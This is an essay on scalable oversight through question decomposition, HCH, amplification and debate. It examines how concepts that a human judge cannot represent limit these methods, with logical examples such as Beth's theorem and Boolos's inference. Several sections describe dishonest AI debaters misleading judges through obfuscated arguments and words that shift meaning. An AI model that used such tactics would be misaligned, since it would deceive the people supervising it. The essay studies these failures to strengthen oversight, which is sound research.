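# Concepts a human judge cannot represent as a limit on question decomposition

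## What question decomposition asks of a judge

Question decomposition is a way to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results no person can check directly. Training a system usually requires some way to tell good output from bad, and people have none for a hard enough task. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot reward the system for getting it right. The proposed solution is to break the hard question into easier ones, repeatedly, until a person, called the judge, can answer those that remain.

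Question decomposition depends on the judge understanding the smallest questions. An AI system may reason with concepts that the judge has no word for and perhaps no way to define. Breaking up a question that involves such concepts can leave small pieces that the judge still cannot understand.

### From one question to a tree

Suppose an American is choosing between Alaska and Bali for a holiday in February. Two levels of decomposition might look like this:

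- Can I get to each place on the dates I have?
  - Do I need a passport for the trip, and do I have one?
  - How long does a new passport take to arrive?
- Which place would I enjoy more?
  - How warm is each of them in February?
  - Would I rather swim or look at glaciers?

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is this procedure with a person at every point of the tree and no limit on the number of people. *Humans Consulting HCH*, a 2016 post by Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018), imagines a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. In the holiday example, the Hugh at the top asks two copies about dates and enjoyment, each of those asks two more, and the four at the bottom answer without consulting anyone. Some copies have to answer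 this way because, as a commenter under the post pointed out, if every Hugh forwards his question unchanged, there is an infinite tower of Hughs and none of them does any work.

Nobody can build HCH, but amplification is a way of training a real system to approximate it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person receives a question and writes a subquestion, which the current AI system answers. After several rounds, the person writes a final answer, and the system trains to predict that answer from the original question alone. At the start, the system's subanswers are random and useless, so it can learn only the answers that the person gives without help. Once it has learned those, its subanswers help the person answer slightly harder questions, the system learns these too, and the process repeats.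 The subanswers only have to help a little, even if they don't make the work efficient, because a slightly better answer still gives the system something to learn from.

Debate puts two AI systems in competition instead. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

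Nobody in this exchange compares the beaches. A debate follows one path down the tree of possible arguments, and a debater who leaves that path, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a false answer should lose to an opponent who can find its weakest point.

### Where the branches end

A leaf question is a subquestion that nobody breaks down further and that the judge must answer directly. In HCH and amplification, it is any question a person answers without delegating. In debate, it is the last point in dispute.

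A mathematical example from Irving and colleagues shows most clearly how much work a leaf can spare the judge. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, and she also gives the count up to the halfway mark. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the interval keeps shrinking until Alice and Bob disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, without ever doing the count herself. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem that, under optimal play, a judge who can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. They present this only as an analogy for human judges.

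The judge still has to know what a prime number is. Without that concept, she could follow every addition and subtraction in the decomposition but would not understand the last question.

The worked examples in this literature mostly do not test decomposition on concepts that a human judge cannot represent. Christiano and colleagues break down a comparison of two public transit designs into usefulness, cost and risks, then usefulness into capacity, likely ridership and general performance, then performance into factors such as delays and waiting times. The question is too big for one person to answer well, but a city councillor would already know every term in the breakdown. Their experiments do not test such concepts either. The five tasks were algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-coded program took the person's place. The system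 learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. This is a useful result about training, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

### The factored cognition hypothesis

HCH, amplification and debate all rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that hard reasoning breaks into small steps, each of which a person can do or check with little context. *Factored Cognition*, which describes the research organisation Ought's project on this hypothesis, starts with a person who has a computer and 15 minutes, and who can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. It is an open question which tasks would stay out of reach if the copies had assistants of their own. Ought is interested in decomposition because it wants people to supervise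 the steps of a system's reasoning as well as the final result, which requires them to understand the breakdown.

In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Rafael Harth (2020) informally describes the hypothesis that each question can be broken into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. The hope is that repeated decomposition ends in questions that a smart person can answer in 15 minutes. If decomposition fails at any one jump in difficulty, performance might stop improving there.

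Harth then tried to make the claim exact in a sequence of posts, also titled *Factored Cognition*, and ended up with two hypotheses.

The HCH version is the hypothesis that, for a fixed person, time limit and message format, the resulting tree of people correctly answers every question in some chosen class. Little more can be formalised, because the people in the tree must find the subquestions themselves and no simple model captures how they do it. Finding good subquestions is hard. For example, a good way to prove that there are infinitely many primes is to ask whether any finite list of primes can be used to construct a new one, but someone who doesn't know the proof will probably not think to ask that.

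In ideal debate, the debaters find the decomposition and the judge only has to judge the last statement. Harth assumes the debaters are as capable as possible. Each statement *s* has a difficulty *d(s)* for the judge, scaled so that the hardest statement she can verify has difficulty 1. An explanation of *s* is a list of statements *s₁, …, sₙ* plus the statement "*s₁, …, sₙ* imply *s*". The first debater gives an answer and explains it. The second debater picks any statement in the explanation, the first explains that one, and so on until the first debater stops and the judge rules on the last statement picked. Under the ideal debate version of the hypothesis, the right answer to every question in the class has a tree of explanations in which every path ends at a statement of difficulty 1 or less.

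Equivalently, let *D₀* be the set of statements the judge can verify directly. Let *D₁* contain those plus every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements in *D₀*, and define *D₂*, *D₃* and so on in the same way. Harth proves that ideal debate can handle a question exactly when its right answer lies in one of these sets. He ended up doubting the HCH version and put the chance that ideal debate works at about 60%.

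So a great deal depends on *D₀*, whose contents depend on which concepts the judge has. The formalism somewhat obscures this because Harth treats a statement as the claim itself, whatever words express it, so the difficulty *d(s)* already includes the work of understanding its terms. When a reader asked where definitions of new terms fit in, Harth answered that they were not part of the model.

The definitions still let the second debater force the judge to rule on a statement that contains a new term. Suppose a statement in the tree uses a concept *C*. Any explanation of that statement includes the claim that the other parts imply it, so this claim also mentions *C*. If the second debater picks the implication every time, *C* never drops out, and since the game has to end, the judge must rule on a leaf that contains *C*. A skilful first debater can make that leaf very simple, perhaps simple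 enough to settle by its form alone, but can keep *C* out of it only by finding an argument that never uses *C*.

### Missing concepts and other failures

A missing concept is one that the AI's reasoning uses but the judge cannot currently represent. For example, an AI might recommend one drug over another because of a pattern in how proteins fold that it tracks reliably but biologists have never named. The recommendation and the prediction that patients will recover are both in plain words, but the step that connects them is not. Irving and colleagues list arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot understand among their own reasons to worry about debate. The same gap leads to work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where its trainers cannot check, and on ascription universality, Christiano's condition that a question-answering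 process be at least as well informed as any computation of a given complexity.

Decomposition can fail in other ways that look similar, such as when an argument is too long. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. She can understand each statement on its own, and in theory she keeps most of her power despite this limit, though they suspect that real people would make more mistakes. More time or a shorter route through the argument would help her.

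Judges can also be biased. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, whatever the logic, so a biased judge can fully understand Bob's argument and still reject it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes among several judges, improving the instructions, and giving more weight to people who judge well. However, a vote helps little if none of the judges has the concept.

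A judge may also lack a fact that involves only familiar concepts, as in the passport example. The traveller had forgotten about the passport, but he understood the objection as soon as Alice raised it because he knew what a passport was. A missing fact can still make a debate useless if neither side can show it to the judge, even though she knows exactly what she is missing. For example, two systems cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

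An observer may find it hard to tell whether a judge failed to understand an argument or was biased. A judge who does not understand the argument still has to pick a winner, and she may well pick the side she agreed with at the start, as a biased judge would.

### Three cases

The trouble a missing concept causes depends on how hard it is to define for the judge. Many concepts have a definition of acceptable length. If the judge in the prime-counting debate has never heard of primes, she only needs to be told that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. She can then settle the leaf by trying divisors, though this may take a while.

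Other concepts can be defined in terms the judge knows, but the definitions are too long. Ought's example is a question about what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two classes of particle, is "spontaneously broken". Physicists can define all of these terms starting from things a school pupil understands, but the definitions take years of coursework to cover, so someone new to the field will not understand them in 15 minutes.

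It is unclear whether a large tree of people could share out the learning. A commenter asked Christiano what could be done with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to put to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass each other pointers, and he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus. Both remarks can be true, because the tree has an enormous amount of time in total, but whoever receives a question about curved spacetime has only one day to make sense of it.

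A concept may also have no definition in the judge's terms. For example, suppose a judge could describe objects only by the distances between their points. Those distances are the same in a left glove and the matching right glove, so no description she could read, however long, would tell them apart. The example is artificial, since real judges know left from right, but it illustrates how a concept with no definition differs from one whose definition is merely long.

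Which case an AI's concepts fall into is partly an empirical matter, but it also depends on the judge and the time limit, which whoever runs the procedure chooses. A physicist, for example, already understands supersymmetry. What counts as the judge's terms is also somewhat debatable. One could always write out the arithmetic by which a neural network computes an internal variable from its input. This gives the variable an extremely long definition if the judge's terms include bare arithmetic, but the variable may have no definition if her terms have to be about things like proteins or gloves.

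The rest requires observing both the concepts that trained systems use and how people judge arguments from someone who knows more than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed studying judges through debates between human experts who know things the judge does not. If judges are not good enough, they wanted to know whether a debate ends with the systems admitting ignorance, which they considered fine, or with one of them misleading the judge, which they thought could be disastrous.

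## Defining an unfamiliar concept in the judge's own terms

When the judge doesn't know a word, the debaters can define it. If the definition contains other words she doesn't know, they can define those too, until only familiar words remain.

Suppose Alice claims that 496 is a perfect number, Bob denies it, and the judge can add and multiply but has never heard of perfect numbers or divisors. Alice explains that a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, and that a proper divisor of 496 is a smaller whole number that gives 496 when multiplied by some whole number. She lists nine of them: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 62, 124 and 248. Bob must then object that a number on the list doesn't belong, that Alice left one out, or that the nine numbers don't add up to 496. If he objects to 62, Alice replies that 62 × 8 = 496, and the judge checks the multiplication.

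Bob could also dispute the step from "496 equals the sum of its proper divisors" to "496 is perfect". The judge would then rule on a leaf that still contains the new term, but this is easy because she only has to compare the step with the definition.

### When a definition exists

Logicians have an exact account of when a new concept can be defined in the judge's own terms. If a theory *T* uses both the new term *C* and the judge's vocabulary, an explicit definition of *C* is a formula *φ(x)*, written only in the judge's vocabulary, such that *T* proves "*C(x)* if and only if *φ(x)*" for every *x*.

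A theory *T* can also fix the meaning of *C* without containing an explicit definition. It does so if any two situations that satisfy *T*, contain the same objects and agree on every familiar term also agree on *C*. In a first-order theory, "all" and "some" range over objects and never over properties of objects. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that such a theory fixes *C* in this way exactly when some finite formula in the familiar terms defines *C*.

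For example, suppose the judge knows the sums and products of some system of numbers that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, and *T* adds three rules for the unfamiliar word "positive":

- Zero is not positive, and for any other number *x*, exactly one of *x* and −*x* is positive.
- The product of two positive numbers is positive.
- Every positive number has a square root in the system.

Together these rules determine which numbers are positive, though none of them is a definition. By the last rule, every positive number is a square. Conversely, the square of any nonzero number *y* is positive, because either *y* or −*y* is positive and both have the same square. So *x* is positive exactly when it is nonzero and equals *y* × *y* for some *y*.

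Without the rule about square roots, there may be no definition. Consider the numbers of the form *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions. Swapping √2 with −√2 throughout preserves every sum and product, but it exchanges a positive number with a negative one. A judge who knew only sums and products could not tell which of the two Alice counted as positive, just as a judge who knew only distances could not tell a left glove from a right one. Beth's theorem implies that whenever a first-order theory has no definition of *C* in the judge's vocabulary, there are two situations that agree on everything in that vocabulary but differ on *C*.

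Beth's theorem is of limited help with an AI's concepts. A neural network doesn't come with a first-order theory of its own concepts, and a judge with no reason to believe *T* has no reason to believe that *φ* captures what the AI means by *C*. Even where a definition exists, the theorem sets no limit on its length. Logicians can also remove *C* without defining it, using Craig's theorem or Ramsey sentences, which preserve what *T* implies in the familiar vocabulary.

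### The cost of writing everything out

The length of such a definition can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each concept is defined using 10 simpler concepts, and that 6 levels separate the AI's concept from words the judge knows. The definition has 10 terms after one level, 100 after two, and 1,000,000 after six. Reading one term a second, nonstop, would take the judge more than eleven days.

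A debate requires much less reading. Bob disputes one of the 10 terms in the top definition, Alice defines it, Bob disputes one of the 10 terms in that definition, and so on. After 6 levels, the judge has read 6 definitions of 10 terms each, or 60 terms. In general, with *b* terms per definition and *k* levels, full expansion produces *b*ᵏ terms, while a debate that follows a single path covers *b* × *k*.

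Formal mathematics has real cases of this kind. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in a system where a computer checks everything down to the axioms. According to the software's count, which the user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) posted in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, the proof relies on 619 other theorems and 12,178 steps in total. If each theorem's proof were copied out again wherever another proof uses it, there would be about 5.9 trillion steps, roughly 480 million times as many. The longest path back to an axiom would still be manageable in a debate, at 84 layers by the software's count or 184 according to Metamath's own page, a discrepancy the user pointed out.

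The work required also depends on what the judge already accepts. Metamath Proof Explorer attributes the proof's length to its treatment of 2 and 4 as complex numbers, which makes it rely on the whole construction of the complex numbers. A similar proof for counting numbers needs fewer steps, and a judge who already accepts ordinary arithmetic needs no proof.

### What a concept hides

Harth's account of learning helps explain why nobody works with the expanded version. In his chess example, someone who thinks about a position for an hour learns many things that she probably can't summarise briefly. Someone who studies one bishop move may need only one short sentence to report that the move is terrible. Harth suggests that the question about the bishop is a proper subproblem because its answer is short, however much work went into finding it. In the same way, three teams can divide up a program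 of 900,000 lines if each needs only a short description of how its part connects to the others. Each team can then ignore most of the other 600,000 lines.

Harth calls this hiding complexity, and he thinks people mostly learn concepts by doing it. A new concept seems complicated because the learner has to attend to all its parts, and it seems simple once she can use it without thinking about them. He also describes, but doesn't defend, the most extreme version of this view, that learning consists almost entirely of hiding complexity.

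If Harth is right, fully expanding a concept removes what made it useful. A judge given the whole definition in a million familiar terms can think about only a few of them at once and may not see why they belong together. Following a single path through the definition is easier because she doesn't see the rest. But she still can't use the concept afterward, so if the AI's next argument relies on it, the debaters have to start over.

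### Boolos's curious inference

Some concepts save so much work that even a single path is too long without them. The best-known example comes from George Boolos's 1987 article "A Curious Inference", which the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, reconstructs and checks by computer. The inference has five premises, each of which holds for all *n* and *x*:

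1. *f*(*n*, 1) = *s*(1)
2. *f*(1, *s*(*x*)) = *s*(*s*(*f*(1, *x*)))
3. *f*(*s*(*n*), *s*(*x*)) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*s*(*n*), *x*))
4. *D*(1)
5. If *D*(*x*), then *D*(*s*(*x*))

The conclusion is *D*(*f*(5, 5)), where 5 is short for *s*(*s*(*s*(*s*(1)))).

If *s*(*x*) is the next number after *x*, the first three premises describe a function that grows extremely fast. *f*(1, *x*) is 2*x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2 to the power *x*, and *f*(3, *x*) is a stack of *x* 2s, each the exponent of the one below. A stack of only five 2s has 19,729 digits, and *f*(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 of them. By the last two premises, 1 has the property *D*, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. Therefore *f*(5, 5) has it too.

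Anyone who knows mathematical induction can see this quickly. A judge who doesn't know it has to go from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to *f*(5, 5). Boolos proved that any such derivation in a standard first-order system has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols, and he called writing one down "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

Second-order logic, in which "all" can also range over properties, allows a proof of about a page. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Let *N* contain whatever has every inductive property. The main step is to show that if *x* and *y* are in *N*, then so is *f*(*x*, *y*). Since 5 is in *N*, so is *f*(5, 5). By premises 4 and 5, *D* is an inductive property, so everything in *N* has it, and we can conclude that *f*(5, 5) has it without working out how large *f*(5, 5) is.

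Finding the short proof depends mainly on having the right definitions. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic, which allows the same kind of definition. The provers could not solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied the definition of "inductive" and one other, several provers found the necessary lemmas themselves and completed a short proof. Combining the two definitions into one made them faster.

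A first-order judge would know every term in the premises and the conclusion. The concept she lacks, *N*, appears only in the middle of the proof, and she cannot define it because its definition refers to all properties. Extra lemmas do not help. As Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) point out in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, the lemma she needs also refers to all properties, so she cannot state it.

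### Why following one path does not rescue this case

Two debaters who keep halving a derivation of *T* steps, as in the prime-counting debate, reach a single step after about log₂ *T* rounds. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues relies on the same exponential reduction. But if *T* is a power tower of 65,536 2s, its logarithm is a tower of 65,535 2s, so the debate would still be far too long for anyone to hold.

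Debate could handle smaller gaps. In *Some more curious inferences*, Ketland (2005) considers 100 people who each live in exactly one of the 99 houses on a street, so at least two must share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation of this conclusion that doesn't refer to numbers or sets would probably have more than 100 million symbols. If a debate halved a derivation of about that size each round, 27 rounds would be enough.

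People don't need the derivation. Ketland reports that non-mathematicians find such inferences obvious, for instance that if 20 people come to a talk and there are 15 handouts, some will have to share. Boolos thought his example showed that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise what follows from what. So human judges are not first-order judges, and the example only models someone who lacks one very powerful concept. It is no evidence about how often an AI's concepts would put people in that position.

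Related results concern removing the lemmas from a proof. Using premise 5 twice proves the lemma that *D* passes from any number to the number two places further on. Using that lemma twice gives a lemma for four places, and 20 lemmas built this way cover 1,048,576 places. Without the lemmas, every place needs its own step. This growth in length is a single exponential, so a debate could cope with it.

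Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed independently in 1979 that removing lemmas can lengthen proofs far more. They found sequences of first-order theorems that have fairly short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without them grow like an exponential stack of 2s (2^2^2...) that gets taller from one theorem to the next. Following one path through such a proof takes only one 2 off the stack. *inductive proofs of validity*, a 1999 message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, announces a first-order truth whose every first-order proof, even with lemmas, needs more symbols than a stack of 1,000 2s.

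### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Reading 60 terms instead of a million works only if Bob knows which term to dispute at each level. Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a debater's win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent would have raised the relevant criticisms.

Barnes studied this with people as the debaters. She told Filan that people who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems in front of online workers who knew very little. Dishonest debaters could build arguments that both sides knew had to contain a mistake, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

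*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number has factors but doesn't find them. To say which of Alice's claims about the intervals is false, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this kind. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval again and he has to guess again. In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, Bob was powerful enough to know the right count for each half.

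There is also a simple way to build such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks some claim *A* that nobody can settle and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the conditional is false, and if *A* is false, the first assertion is false. So exactly one of them is false, and Bob can't tell which. By choosing further claims carefully, Alice can split each assertion in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

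Bob can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. This problem is probably worse when the judge lacks the relevant concepts. A physicist can often convince another physicist in a few sentences because they share concepts that hide most of the complexity. The argument becomes long only when she has to spell it out for a layperson, and each added step could contain a mistake.

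One solution is to make Alice write out the full argument, in terms the judge understands, before Bob answers. Bob then only has to point to a gap in the text. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, works roughly like this, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a significant sacrifice to lose the ability to look at only a small part of the argument. In the example above, Alice would again have to write out a million terms.

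### Prover-estimator debate

In the alternative that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of trying to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim up in turn. She gains points if his next set of probabilities disagrees with the earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if it disagrees in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

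Suppose Alice produces ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he is off by about one point. Since her winnings depend on the size of his errors, she gains very little. Similarly, a code reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it can say which parts he doubts and ask the programmer for tests.

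Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each step has a small, fixed number of subclaims, Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot reliably distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does. A dishonest Alice therefore gains almost nothing on average, even if she obfuscates.

Winning is harder for an honest Alice than in ordinary debate, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims at once. The guarantee that she wins requires that she can answer every subclaim in her own breakdown correctly and that the breakdown is stable. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority,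 so *ρ* is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

If no stable breakdown exists, Bob can defeat a true argument, but he can still defeat false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety. They also think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain claims.

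Chains of definitions can easily be too unstable. If a concept applies only when all ten of its parts do, then a 1% doubt about each part can add up to a 10% doubt about the concept, so *ρ* is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1 divided by *ρ* to the power *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of levels. With six levels, this is one ten-millionth. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that to keep a dishonest Alice from winning as much, and in the theorem the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the error he allows. It therefore grows by a factor of at least 100 trillion, so writing out the million terms would take less computation. This calculation applies the theorem's general bounds to an invented case, and a cleverer Bob might need much less. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only where *ρ* is well below the number of subclaims per step. A concept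 that applies when most of its signs are present, as with some medical diagnoses, would suit the method better than one that requires every part.

In the proof, human judgement is an oracle that always answers a small enough question correctly. Prover-estimator debate can therefore help when the judge understands every leaf and the debaters can't find the bad one, but the proof assumes that she can answer whichever leaf the debate ends on.

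## Checking steps whose words the judge does not understand

A judge can sometimes answer a leaf question without knowing what its words mean. For example, anyone can see that if every florp is a wug and no wug is blue, then no florp is blue. The argument is valid because of its form, so it stays valid whatever "florp" and "wug" mean, as long as each word keeps one meaning throughout. If debaters could always reduce a dispute to a step like this, they would not have to define the AI's concepts for the judge.

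### The dispute over Lemma 23.8

Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that is thousands of pages long and belongs to a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice rejects the proof and says that it first goes wrong on page 1729, at Lemma 23.8. Bob defends the lemma as a trivial consequence of Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of the words in any of these, so the debaters continue until they disagree about a single small inference. It might be this one:

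1. The free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a certain forgetful functor.
2. That forgetful functor is unique.
3. Any functor's left adjoint is unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

These terms come from category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them. A group is a set with a certain kind of rule for combining its elements in pairs, such as the integers with addition. A forgetful functor keeps a group's elements and drops the rule, while the free functor builds a group from a set.

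The judge can settle a dispute without any of this. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the first three statements, and Alice rejects the fourth. The judge can compare the argument from these statements with a familiar one. The heir to a house is the eldest child of its owner, each house has only one owner, and each owner has only one eldest child, so each house has only one heir. The two arguments have the same form, so if the judge accepts the one about houses, she should accept the one about functors and declare Bob the winner.

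By naming Lemma 23.8 as the *first* mistake, Alice accepts everything before it. If the lines of the proof are *p₁, …, pₙ* and Alice names *pₖ*, the only question left is whether *pₖ* follows from *p₁, …, pₖ₋₁*. If she later rejects an earlier line, the judge can see that she has contradicted herself, even without understanding either line. If she had only said that the proof contained a mistake somewhere, she could respond to Bob's defence of statement 4 by rejecting statement 3, then reject the theorem behind it once he had defended that, and so on through thousands of pages.

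The judge never finds out whether the first three statements are true. She trusts that Alice would have attacked one of them if it were false. This works only if Alice can find the earliest mistake. If she knows the proof is flawed but can't say where, as with an obfuscated argument, she has to guess, and Bob can win with a bad proof.

The rule also requires an argument whose steps come in a definite order, and each step must either follow or not. Many arguments are not like this. For example, a report that weighs ten pieces of evidence for and against a new railway may reach the wrong conclusion without containing a first mistake.

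### What DEBATE = PSPACE assumes

Irving and colleagues' main theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, shows how much a judge could in principle settle by following rules. Suppose she has a fixed procedure *H* that answers a question *q* with yes or no in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On her own, she can answer only the questions that *H* answers directly.

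If an AI system can also give her a piece of evidence *x*, she can settle questions in the class NP, which have the form "is there an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes?" For example, a completed large sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. If a second system can respond with *y*, the question becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes?" Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

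Here is a small case. Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be true or false. The question is whether there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* that makes both of these hold:

- At least one of *x* and *y* is true.
- *y* and *z* are different.

Alice picks "true" for *x*, Bob picks whatever he likes for *y*, and Alice picks the opposite for *z*. The judge substitutes the three values and sees that both conditions hold. With 200 variables, there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations, but a debate needs only 200 choices. Computer scientists can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind, and the judge doesn't need to know whether the formula came from a board game or a physics simulation.

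Go is an example of how a judge can check a step without understanding the concept behind it. When AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do, proposes a move, a novice can't tell on their own whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, the two copies can play to the end, and the novice can count the score. AlphaZero may have chosen the move because of a pattern that no human player has ever named, but the novice doesn't need to know the pattern because the rules of Go determine who won.

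The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the debaters play optimally and that the judge applies *H* without error, even though a debater may be searching for an input on which she would make a mistake. It also assumes that whoever sets up the debate can choose a suitable judge for each problem. This is easy in Go, because the rules fit on a page and a novice can learn them. But nobody can write down an *H* for "is this drug safe?" or "is this policy wise?", so a debate on these questions depends on whatever procedure the judge already follows in her head.

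The theorem also holds for a judge who can follow only three statements at a time, as long as the statements have polynomial length. An amateur Go judge can check each move against the rules and then look at the final score, because the board position preserves nearly everything that matters from earlier moves. Ordinary sentences preserve less of what came before them. If Alice defines a term in statement 5 and uses it again in statement 80, a judge who can see only statements 78 to 80 can't tell whether it still means the same thing.

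### Words that change their meaning

A judge who doesn't understand the words in an argument can still check its form, but this is only useful if each word keeps its meaning. Suppose Alice wants to show that a drug is harmless. She argues that the drug is inert and that inert substances are harmless. If Bob disputes the first claim, she explains that "inert" means that the drug doesn't react with other drugs, and she shows the judge laboratory results. If he disputes the second claim, she explains that an inert substance doesn't react with anything in the body. Each claim is true under its own definition and the argument is valid in form, but the drug may still be harmful.

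Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). If people judge only the leaves, they may never see the two definitions together. Some forms of debate, such as cross-examination, punish a debater for inconsistent claims at the same level of the argument. Prover-estimator debate doesn't, but the researchers hope a future protocol can combine the two approaches.

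The functor example contains a mild version of the same problem. When mathematicians say that left adjoints are unique, they normally mean "unique up to isomorphism", so any two of them match perfectly but can be different objects. For example, two textbooks may construct the free group on the same set in different ways. A judge who takes "unique" to mean "there is exactly one" will accept a conclusion that is false as she understands it. Her misreading does harm only if a debater relies on it in a later step.

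### Where form stops helping

Irving and colleagues' worry about concepts that the judge cannot understand mainly concerns informal reasoning. If the debaters can work with such a concept mechanically, the judge can check that they followed the procedure. But people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and Irving and colleagues think debates about such concepts are challenging to hold.

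The legal concept of negligence is a reasonable example. Suppose Alice argues that a driver was negligent and that negligent drivers must pay for the damage they cause, so this driver must pay. A judge who has never heard of negligence can confirm that the conclusion follows. But if Bob denies that the driver was negligent, the judge cannot settle the dispute by checking the form of the argument. Alice can explain that a negligent driver takes less care than a reasonable person would, but then she and Bob will argue about what a reasonable person would have done in the rain at that speed. No list of rules settles this, and lawyers learn to apply the concept partly by studying many cases.

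A dispute over a premise in mathematics eventually leads back to definitions and axioms, but in the negligence case it leads to a verdict about one particular driver, and the judge needs the concept to reach that verdict. The debaters in the functor example avoided this difficulty because they agreed on every premise. The safety case sketch raises a related concern that "research taste" in AI research may be hard to defend by deductive argument because people learn it from many examples.

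A debate also follows only one line of evidence, while many judgements combine several. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. If Alice gives the total cost of a railway, Bob can dispute the cost of one bridge. But suppose five witnesses give the same account and all of them heard it from the same person. Alice may quote each witness accurately but wrongly count them as five independent sources. To see why this is a mistake, the judge needs to understand how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

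#### New methods of reasoning

An AI might also reason by a method that the judge doesn't yet accept. Irving and colleagues compare such a judge to someone who has never encountered probabilistic reasoning. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and a test gives the right result 99% of the time, whether or not the person has the disease. A patient tests positive. Bob says she almost certainly has the disease, and Alice says the chance is only about 9%. A judge who knows nothing about probability is likely to side with Bob.

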